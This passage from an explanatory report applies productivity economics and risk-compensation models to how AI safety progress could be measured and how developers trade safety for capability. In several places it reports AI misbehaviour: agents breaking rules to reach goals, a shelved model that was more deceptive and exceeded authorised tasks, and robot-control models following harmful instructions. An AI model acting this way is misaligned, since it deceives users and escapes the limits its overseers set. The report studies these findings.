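Knittel points out that some questions don't require separating the effects of spending from those of knowledge. For example, a regulator can use the year terms as they are to estimate what fuel economy the industry could reach if current trends continue. But judging whether *research* moved the frontier does require separating them, and this is a much larger problem in AI because developers' spending on computing power has grown enormously.

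### Which manufacturers were ahead

In most versions of the equation, Knittel adds a separate term for each manufacturer, which measures how much fuel economy the manufacturer gets from a given weight and power. In the working paper's ranking by this term, Honda came first for passenger cars, followed by Toyota, GMC and Nissan. Honda's cars went nearly 7% further on a gallon than comparable Fords and 13% further than comparable Hyundais.

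The ranking was different for light trucks. Volvo led, GMC beat all three Japanese companies, and Honda was the only one of the three to beat Ford. In passenger cars, Honda's lead over Ford grew from 3.1% in the first half of the period to 9.3% in the second. Ford's cars improved throughout, but most other manufacturers' cars improved faster.

Wang and colleagues found large gaps in safety between different developers' models of similar capability, which suggests that AI developers differ more than carmakers do. The industry could therefore become much safer even if the less safe developers only caught up with the safest ones.

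Knittel's year terms can't separate catch-up by lagging manufacturers from a shift in the frontier, because the equation is fitted to the average car rather than the best one. Suppose Honda gets 30 miles per gallon from a car of a given size in two different years, while everyone else improves from 20 to 25. The year term rises even though the best attainable fuel economy hasn't changed.

### Separating catch-up from frontier shift

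The Malmquist index makes this separation by measuring each producer against the best practice of its own year, and then measuring how far best practice has moved. JuliaHub's *The Malmquist index*, a guide to software that computes it, traces the index to a 1982 paper by Caves, Christensen and Diewert.

Suppose a developer raises its safety score from 56 to 72 without changing its capability, while the best score attainable at that capability rises from 70 to 80. The developer was at 56/70, or 80%, of the frontier and is now at 72/80, or 90%. Its catch-up is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. The frontier has moved by 80/70 = 1.143. The two multiply to the whole improvement:

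72/56 = 1.286 = 1.125 × 1.143.

Nearly half of this developer's progress came from using methods that someone already had.

Most developers also change their capability, so the calculation needs a term for movement along the frontier. Let F₀ and F₁ be the best attainable safety in the earlier and later year, and let the developer go from (C₀, S₀) to (C₁, S₁). Then

- catch-up = [S₁/F₁(C₁)] / [S₀/F₀(C₀)]
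- frontier shift = √{[F₁(C₀)/F₀(C₀)] × [F₁(C₁)/F₀(C₁)]}
- movement = √{[F₀(C₁)/F₀(C₀)] × [F₁(C₁)/F₁(C₀)]}

and the three multiply to S₁/S₀. The Malmquist index is the product of catch-up and frontier shift. The square roots average the shift at the old and new capability levels, since the frontier may have moved further at one than at the other.

Suppose the old frontier allows safety of 70 at capability 90 and 50 at capability 100, and the new one allows 80 and 60 at the same capabilities. A developer goes from capability 90 and safety 56 to capability 100 and safety 54. Catch-up is again 1.125, the shift is 1.171 and the movement is 0.732. Their product is 0.964, so the developer's safety score fell by about 4%, yet its Malmquist index is 1.32. The developer got closer to a frontier that was moving outward, but increasing capability lowered its safety score by slightly more than those two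 changes raised it.

*Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) applied the method to 17 economies from 1979 to 1988. Productivity grew fastest in Japan, but almost half of that growth came from catching up to the frontier. Productivity in the United States grew slightly faster than average, and all of that growth came from shifts in the frontier itself.

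The index uses ratios, which depend on the scale, and this weakness matters more for safety scores than for national output. If we count failures instead of successes in the example at constant capability, the developer's failures fall from 44 to 28 while the lowest attainable falls from 30 to 20. The frontier shift is then 30/20 = 1.5 and the catch-up only 1.048. For the same developer and tests, counting successes gives a fairly even split between catch-up and shift, while counting failures gives almost all shift. An evaluator should choose the scale before calculating, and failures are usually the better choice because harm depends on how often a system fails.

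The frontier also usually runs through the best systems observed, so one lucky test result can move it for everybody. Separating frontier shifts from catch-up doesn't identify what caused either. If a company copies a rival's published method, its improvement counts only as catch-up, even if the research behind that method moved the frontier.

### A Malmquist index for AI prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) has already applied the index to AI models, with price as the input and a quality score as the output, but it does not include safety. An index value above 1 indicates an improvement.

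| Period | Catch-up | Frontier shift | Malmquist index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 0.733 | 2.909 | 2.132 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 0.994 | 4.133 | 4.107 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.035 | 1.000 | 1.035 |

On these figures, the best quality available per dollar roughly quadrupled during 2024, and other models just about kept pace. The frontier then didn't move at all in 2025, which is hard to believe given how much AI improved that year. Du's method may explain this, because it assumes constant returns, meaning that the best quality per dollar any model achieves should be available at every level of quality. Suppose the best-value model is a tiny one that scores 30 and costs one cent per million tokens. A model that scores 90 should then cost three cents, and any that costs more counts as inefficient, even if nobody knows how to build one so cheaply.

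Of the 318 models on sale in March 2026, only two were on Du's frontier, both made by the company Liquid and priced at one cent. The average model had an efficiency of 0.087, as if its price were more than eleven times too high. Prices also include profit, so a price war can look like a technical advance. A safety frontier drawn this way would have similar problems. A weak model that fails at harmful tasks because it fails at most tasks could set the standard for all the others, so the evaluator should compare only systems of similar capability.

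### The same regression for AI models

The equivalent of Knittel's equation for AI would be

ln(failures) = T + D + β × capability + γ × ln(compute) + error,

where failures is the share of safety tests a model fails. T has a value for each year and D for each developer. If T falls, models fail fewer tests than earlier ones with the same capability and computing power, which is evidence of an outward shift. A low D means that a developer's systems are safer than others like them. If β is positive, more capability comes with more failures, as a trade-off implies. Including compute keeps extra spending from passing for progress.

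Suppose T falls by 0.36 over two years, β is 0.03 per point of capability, and the average model gains ten points while compute stays the same. The shift alone would cut failures by 30%, since e^−0.36 ≈ 0.70, and the gain in capability alone would raise them by 35%. Together they would cut failures by only 6%, so someone who looked only at the raw failure rate would miss most of the progress, as with cars. A real study would probably use a logistic regression, because some models fail no tests and zero has no logarithm, but the terms would mean much the same.

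Economists have used this design to study capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates models' errors to training compute, with separate effects for time and developer. For safety, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated a frontier across developers while holding capability and cost fixed, though two come fairly close.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. For 45 open-weight models, Nakao and Takemoto related this rate to size, release date and model family. The rate was 13 points lower for a model released one standard deviation later, and 10.5 points lower for one a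 standard deviation larger.

The effect of release date resembles Knittel's year terms, but it doesn't measure a shift in the frontier. The regression uses model size as a proxy for both capability and compute, and it doesn't include refusals of harmless instructions. Newer models could therefore be safer because their developers chose stricter settings. The analysis also found no remaining differences between model families, but it covered just four, and Nakao and Takemoto treat that result as only suggestive.

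*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three releases from each of seven model families on one programming benchmark. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 answers to each of 119 tasks. One check tested whether the code worked, and another attacked it to see whether it was secure. In every family, the newest release wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest.

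The study's main measure is the share of answers that work but are insecure, which it calls the functionality-security gap. For Google's leading models, this gap hardly changed, going from about 31% to 28%, even though the models got better at both writing working code and making it secure. The share of answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the insecure share of *working* code fell from about 45% to 30%. OpenAI's gap narrowed by 17.5 points over the same three stages. The comparison doesn't adjust for compute, so it can't establish how much of either company's improvement came from new knowledge.

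### Too few models, and too little variety among them

Knittel had data on hundreds of cars for each year. For AI, *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI on about 165 models at or near the frontier of capability. Spread over ten developers and four years, that is about four models per developer per year, and many are variants of one another.

Newer models are also usually more capable, which makes it hard to separate the effects of release year and capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If the ordinary correlation is about as high, the margin of error on a steady yearly trend is roughly twice as large as it would be if the two were unrelated, because 1/√(1 − 0.88²) ≈ 2.1. Reducing it to that smaller margin would take more than four times as many models.

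Small models can help, because a small model released this year may be about as capable as a large one from two years ago. Comparing the two shows what changed over time at equal capability. Santos de Moura and colleagues included small models wherever a family had them. In 13 of 22 comparisons, the gaps for the small and large models didn't differ significantly. The small model's gap was wider in eight of the other nine. An evaluator should also compare small and large models from the same year, to check that size isn't responsible for the difference.

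### Tests that change

Knittel used the Environmental Protection Agency's fuel test as a common measure across 26 years. Safety tests rarely stay useful that long, because models reach perfect scores or developers train on the questions. If models from 2024 were tested on an old test and models from 2026 on a harder one, the year terms would combine the change in the models with the change in the tests.

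Running some models on both versions of a test can make scores on the two comparable. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated safety test, tested 14 models on both its new questions and those from the 2024 version, with the same model as judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new questions, so a model that scores 0.70 on the new test is roughly as safe as one that scored 0.76 on the old one. This correction is approximate, since two models scored slightly higher on the new questions and two had perfect scores on both.

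Those perfect scores, for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came entirely from filters that blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. A regression that treated the scores as properties of the models would attribute the filters' effect to safety training. Evaluators should therefore test each model with and without its filters where they can.

Rerunning old models on every new test is better still. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this for nine model families, using 40 scenarios in which an agent might break rules to reach a goal. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four, including Grok, where the rate rose by 22.8 percentage points, and GPT, where it rose by 14.9. Old models can be rerun only while they remain available, so developers could help by keeping withdrawn models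 accessible to evaluators.

### Undisclosed spending and unreleased models

Knittel knew the price of each car, but developers of the leading AI models seldom publish how much compute they used, and almost never how much of it went to safety. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* notes that parameter counts and training data sizes are rarely available for large proprietary models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of capability tests, could use compute figures for only 58 models. It also found that release date and compute explain some of the same variation, probably because later models are larger.

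Ignoring spending on safety can make a shift look much larger than it is. Suppose failures at a given capability fall by 30% while developers double their safety spending, and that doubling alone would cut failures by 19%. New knowledge then accounts for a fall of only about 14%, since 0.70/0.81 ≈ 0.86. To correct for spending, an evaluator needs to know how much each developer spends on safety training, human raters and monitoring. Even rough ranges, disclosed in confidence, would be much more useful than no figures.

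Leaving out unreleased models causes a different error. Suppose a developer's candidate models have failure rates spread evenly between 2% and 12%. If it releases only those below 8%, its products fail 5% of the time on average. If it tightens the limit to 4%, the average falls to 3%. Customers get safer products, but the developer is building the same range of models as before. An outsider who sees failures fall by 40% might credit better methods.

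Test results for rejected candidates would reveal this. Developers have these results, and government testers may have some. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models, and could estimate year terms from its own data without identifying any company. So far, the public has seen only broader conclusions. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes safeguards as improving, though every tested system could still be bypassed in some way and protection varied between companies. Safeguards could have improved because the frontier shifted, or only because companies spent more.

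### Developers choose their own points

The hardest problem, which more models and better records would not solve, is that each developer chooses where on its curve to build. Suppose developer A has better methods and can reach any point on the line from (90, 80) to (100, 60), while developer B can reach only the line from (90, 70) to (100, 50). If A builds a system at (94, 72) and B builds one at (90, 70), a line through the two systems slopes upward. It matches neither developer's curve, since both curves slope downward.

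In Nakao and Takemoto's results, the rate of ethical violations was almost unrelated to the rate of refusing harmless instructions across all 72 models, with a rank correlation of −0.10. The correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so within each family, models that committed fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Pooling models from different companies hid this trade-off, though seven models per family is a small sample.

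Knittel faced the same problem. He assumes that a car's weight and power are unrelated to how skilled its manufacturer is with that particular car. Adding the manufacturer terms to his equation, which compare each company's cars with one another, hardly changed his results, and he takes this as a sign that any remaining error is small. The same step would help with AI, but less reliably, because a developer's methods may improve so much between releases that its own models also lie on different curves.

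The cleanest remedy is to observe one product at several settings. Honda sold the 2009 Accord in the United States with engines of 177 or 271 horsepower, which got 24 and 22 miles per gallon. In Britain, where fuel cost more, it also offered a 154-horsepower version that got 31. The two countries test fuel economy differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that one company chose different trade-offs between power and fuel economy for different customers in the same year.

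AI developers could provide better data by releasing one model at three or four levels of safeguards. Evaluators could then measure the slope of its curve directly, because the underlying model and the methods would be the same at every level. Repeating the measurement on each new model would show how far the curve had moved. Anthropic already sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, which gives two points to those with access to both. With openly available models, researchers can create the levels themselves by changing a filter's threshold or blending weights.

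The testing itself doesn't have to be expensive. Santos de Moura and colleagues budgeted $600 to run each of eight proprietary models 100 times on all 119 tasks. But outsiders can't buy access to the settings that a developer tried and decided not to sell.

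## What developers do when safety becomes cheaper

When the frontier shifts outward, a developer can build a safer system, a more capable one, or one that is somewhat better on both. Knittel found that American carmakers used more than half of their engineering progress to make cars more powerful and heavier. An AI developer that uses a safety technique in the same way takes more risks because the technique has made each one less dangerous. This is called risk compensation.

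### The safety-performance model

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this response in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and every company learns of it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

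Two effects produce this result in the model. Systems become safer at any given level of performance. But each company can also raise performance with less added risk than before, and it does so to beat its rivals. The second effect can cancel the first completely.

A safety technique always reduces risk when companies have reached what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. Further performance is prohibitively expensive there, so companies cannot respond to the technique by increasing performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary. Companies that hold back for safety's sake can still speed up, and a small safety improvement may only encourage them to do so.

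The model leaves out any effect of safety research in pushing the performance boundary outward, which would allow some risk compensation even there. In a few versions, a breakthrough raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race.

### A worked case

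The mechanism doesn't need rivals. Suppose one developer chooses a performance level P, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is 1 − kP, where k is the risk added by each unit of performance. The system is worth P to the developer if nothing goes wrong and nothing if there is a disaster. The developer therefore maximises

P(1 − kP),

which gives P = 1/(2k). When k is 0.5, the developer chooses P = 1, and safety is 0.5. A breakthrough that halves k to 0.25 would raise safety to 0.75 if the developer kept P at 1. Instead, the developer doubles P to 2, and safety stays at 0.5.

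Now suppose nobody can build a system with P above 2. If k falls to 0.1, the developer would prefer P = 5 but has to stop at 2, so safety rises to 0.8.

The result changes if the developer also loses 1 in a disaster, for example through legal damages. The developer then maximises P(1 − kP) − kP, which gives P = (1 − k)/(2k). The table compares the two developers, with P capped at 2 for both.

| Risk per unit of performance, k | P with no loss | Safety | P with a loss of 1 | Safety |
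|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

For the developer with something to lose, halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers safety from 0.75 to 0.625. When k is 1, this developer builds nothing, so nothing can go wrong. As k falls, the system it can build becomes more valuable while the loss stays at 1, so the loss influences its choice less. Safety improves again only after the developer reaches the cap. An evaluator who observed only the step from 0.5 to 0.25 would conclude that safety research backfires, whereas observing only the step from 0.2 to 0.1 would lead them to conclude that it works perfectly.

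### What drives the result

These figures depend heavily on the form of the equations. Halving k removes the most risk from the most powerful systems, so developers lose less safety when they raise performance. A technique that removes a fixed amount of risk has a different effect. Suppose safety is 1 − c − kP, with k at 0.5, and a technique cuts c from 0.2 to 0. The developer raises P from 0.8 to 1, and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Safety would have reached 0.6 had P stayed the same, so the developer keeps half of the safety gain and gives up the other half for higher performance.

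The result also depends on how the benefit grows with performance. In the worked case, each unit of performance is worth as much as the one before. If the benefit is instead the logarithm of 1 + P, each further unit is worth less, and halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 raises P from about 0.85 to 1.57 and safety from 0.57 to 0.61. Redwood Research's claim that capability research increases the safety budget also relies on diminishing returns. A developer that already has a very useful system loses less by giving up some usefulness.

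The developer must also know how much safer the technique has made its systems. Suppose it believes k has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, but k has fallen only to 0.4. It doubles P to 2, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.2. With an accurate measurement, it would have chosen P = 1.25 and kept safety at 0.5. Overestimating a shift can therefore leave systems less safe than if there had been no shift, which is a practical reason to test techniques as carefully as the earlier sections recommend.

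Adding a rival changes who benefits. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of fixed value, each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total performance, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Each then chooses P = 1/(3k), and safety is two-thirds for any k. Halving k doubles the performance of both systems but doesn't change either developer's chance of winning or of avoiding a disaster. Each rival's expected payoff therefore stays at one-third of the prize's value, whereas the lone developer's doubled when k fell from 0.5 to 0.25. Any benefit from the breakthrough goes to the people who use the rivals' systems.

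### Racing and restraint

These calculations treat the choice of performance as a single decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that react to each other and can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

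Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. In one, both always race. In another, which they call pacing, the leader lets its rival catch up if safety isn't too far behind, and both then advance exactly as fast as the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it, and λ the risk of disaster per unit of time above the threshold. If λ is constant, pacing is an equilibrium when

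λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and racing is an equilibrium when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.8.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Pacing requires λ of at least | Racing requires λ of at most | Equilibria when λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress favours restraint here because it leaves a firm less to gain from racing. If safety advances at rate g, a racing firm pulls ahead of safety, and of any rival that keeps pace with safety, by only 1 − g per unit of time.

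In this example, fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium, but that result depends on the risk jumping to 0.8 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the risk instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also keeps a racing firm closer to the threshold, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With their example values of α and β and a discount rate of 3, their formula implies that racing remains an equilibrium at any g below 1 if the risk rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

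Where both equilibria exist, both firms would generally prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down if a firm can hide its internal models long enough to build a large lead before its rival responds.

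Risk compensation need not be harmful. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold, turning every improvement in safety into capability, yet the risk stays at zero. The model assumes that safety progresses at the same speed whatever the firms do, but a company that employs many of the world's alignment researchers could change that speed by deciding what they work on.

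*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety research and capability research as competing uses of computing power. In the baseline, if three companies race, a period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a rule that set the same pace for every company would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

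Gan also considers a rule that forces every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, but leaves them free to race. This lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. One reason is that safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. The other is that the rule doesn't remove the reward for arriving first. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan's figures depend on his assumptions. In particular, he chose how strongly the companies compete so that they would race at the speed he assumed.

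### When computing power becomes cheaper

A fall in the price of computing power makes both safety and performance cheaper. It is a growth in resources rather than new knowledge, but a regulator may be able to influence it through taxes or subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide computing power between the two. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster. It rises with the computing power spent on it, to the power α, and falls as performance rises, to the power θ. Performance rises with its own computing power to the power β. (These α and β differ from those of Fudenberg and Koh.)

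Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with odds of safety of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, buys four times as much computing power for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, its odds of safety rise by a factor of 1.41, and its chance of safety becomes 85%. If θ is 2, its odds halve, and its chance falls to 67%. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues conclude that more expensive computing power improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β, meaning that the added difficulty of securing more capable systems outweighs the benefit of extra safety spending.

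They also find that a small subsidy to one developer may increase risk by intensifying the competition. A large enough subsidy leaves rivals practically unable to compete, so the recipient can focus on safety, provided that it would also suffer from a disaster. They found these equilibria numerically, and nobody has good estimates of θ for real systems.

### A race between volunteers

All these models assume that developers calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played a simple race game in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and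 then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or the players split the prize if they tied.

Only the winner, or players who tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

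Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% resembles a safety breakthrough, because the same behaviour becomes less dangerous. A player who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 45% risk with the 90% maximum and a 30% risk with the 60% maximum. People didn't choose Unsafe noticeably more often when the maximum was lower, so the experiment found no sign of risk compensation between those two levels.

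The rules may explain part of this, because they made some unsafe play attractive at both risk levels. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safely, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for never choosing Unsafe.

Players responded more to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in the round after a rival chose it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being further ahead was estimated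 to raise those odds.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the patterns as associations, not proof of cause. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have acted without a rival. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no say in the race.

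### Safer cars and faster drivers

Economists have studied risk compensation longest in driving. In the 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features in new cars. Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that these rules made accidents less harmful but also encouraged drivers to take more risks. According to *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*, an Econlib post by the economist David Henderson, Peltzman found that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, so total deaths didn't fall.

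Later studies mostly found that drivers offset less of the safety benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering improvements far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would tell a student who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory, and says the remaining debate is about how large the effect is in each case.

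Some of the best evidence comes from seat belt laws, because American states adopted them in different years. Using data from 1983 to 2019, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) found in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5–9%. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most versions of the analysis showed no clear change in those deaths. Several versions that gave populous states more weight did show an increase when states strengthened an existing law, so riskier driving may still have offset some of the benefit.

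Drivers may need years to notice that they are safer and change their habits, so timing matters. In one of Anderson and colleagues' analyses, deaths inside vehicles fell by about 4% in the year a law took effect (not statistically significant) and by 8% after four or more years. If gradual risk compensation had been strong enough to cancel the benefit, the reduction would have shrunk over time.

Other safety devices did less well. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Mannering, Maheshri and Winston, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. The 2023 study *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this risk compensation was "at best partial".

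Motor racing is a closer parallel to AI development because drivers compete, and a slightly faster one can win. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But Jayski's *Study* (2007), a racing site's report on the research, adds that total injuries still fell, because the extra accidents only partly offset the better protection.

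These results are a reason to doubt that AI developers would routinely cancel the whole benefit of a safety technique. They are weaker evidence about how much of the benefit developers would cancel. A racing driver risks his or her own body, whereas an AI company's customers and the public would bear much of the harm from its mistakes. Drivers on public roads also reach a speed beyond which going faster isn't useful, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI.

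### Release decisions in 2026

A developer that uses a shift in the frontier to gain capability releases more capable models at about the same risk as before. One that becomes willing to sacrifice more for safety gives up usefulness that it would previously have kept. Several decisions in 2026 allow a rough comparison, but all of them lack the measurements needed to be sure.

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic gave up sales for safety, as a developer with a larger safety budget would, but a developer whose preferences haven't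 changed will also hold back more when a model is more dangerous. In the worked case, raising k from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the developer without a loss cut P from 2 to 1. The April decision is therefore not clearly a sign of a larger budget or of a developer using the gains from a shift in the frontier.

Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. Its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic seems to have used a shift in the frontier to release more capability, because safeguards let it sell capability that it had recently withheld, and filters had become much cheaper to run. It kept some of the gain as safety by giving Fable 5's cybersecurity filters an unusually wide safety margin. Part of the change may also have come from outside the model. Organisations with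 early access had two months to fix flaws in their software, which would make the same hacking ability less dangerous.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A Reuters story that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

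This is the clearest sign of a larger safety budget among these decisions, because OpenAI both tightened its requirements and accepted a delay. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to do so. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI may have given up less by withholding it than it seems.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI may have found a better way to train it, or may have made it less capable or more restricted to pass the tests. We therefore can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI used a shift in the frontier to gain capability or gave up more capability or usefulness for safety.

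### When more capability is worth the risk

Risk compensation can have benefits, since developers that use a shift in the frontier to increase capability produce something people may value. Henderson made this argument about cars when Peltzman first presented his results at a workshop. If safer cars let people drive faster, they save time, which is a benefit even if deaths don't fall. Peltzman was asking whether the rules had met their goal of reducing deaths, not whether they had made people better off.

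The reply is strongest when risk stays the same. In the first version of the worked case, halving k doubles performance and leaves the chance of disaster at 50%. Anyone who benefits from better systems gains, and nobody faces a higher risk unless the more powerful system would cause a larger disaster.

Whether a breakthrough helps the public is harder to judge when risk rises. For the developer with a loss of 1, the breakthrough raises performance from 0.5 to 1.5 and the chance of disaster from 25% to 37.5%. Suppose the public gains P from a safe system, as the developer does, and loses D in a disaster. The public's expected result is 0.375 − 0.25D before the breakthrough and 0.9375 − 0.375D afterwards, so the breakthrough helps the public if D is less than 4.5.

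That comparison assumes the developer will build the system. If D is 3, the breakthrough helps the public by cutting its expected loss from 0.375 to about 0.19, but the public would be even better off if nobody built the system. If D is 10, the public's expected loss rises from about 2.1 to 2.8. The developer's own expected payoff rises from 0.125 to about 0.56 in all of these cases, so it has no reason of its own to stop.

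Drivers who save ten minutes and AI companies that release a stronger model can both be acting reasonably for themselves. Whether other people gain depends on how much of the benefit reaches them and how much of the harm they would bear. For a faulty chatbot, D may be small enough that the extra capability is worth having. For a disaster that could kill a large part of humanity, even a small increase in risk could outweigh the benefits of a much better system.
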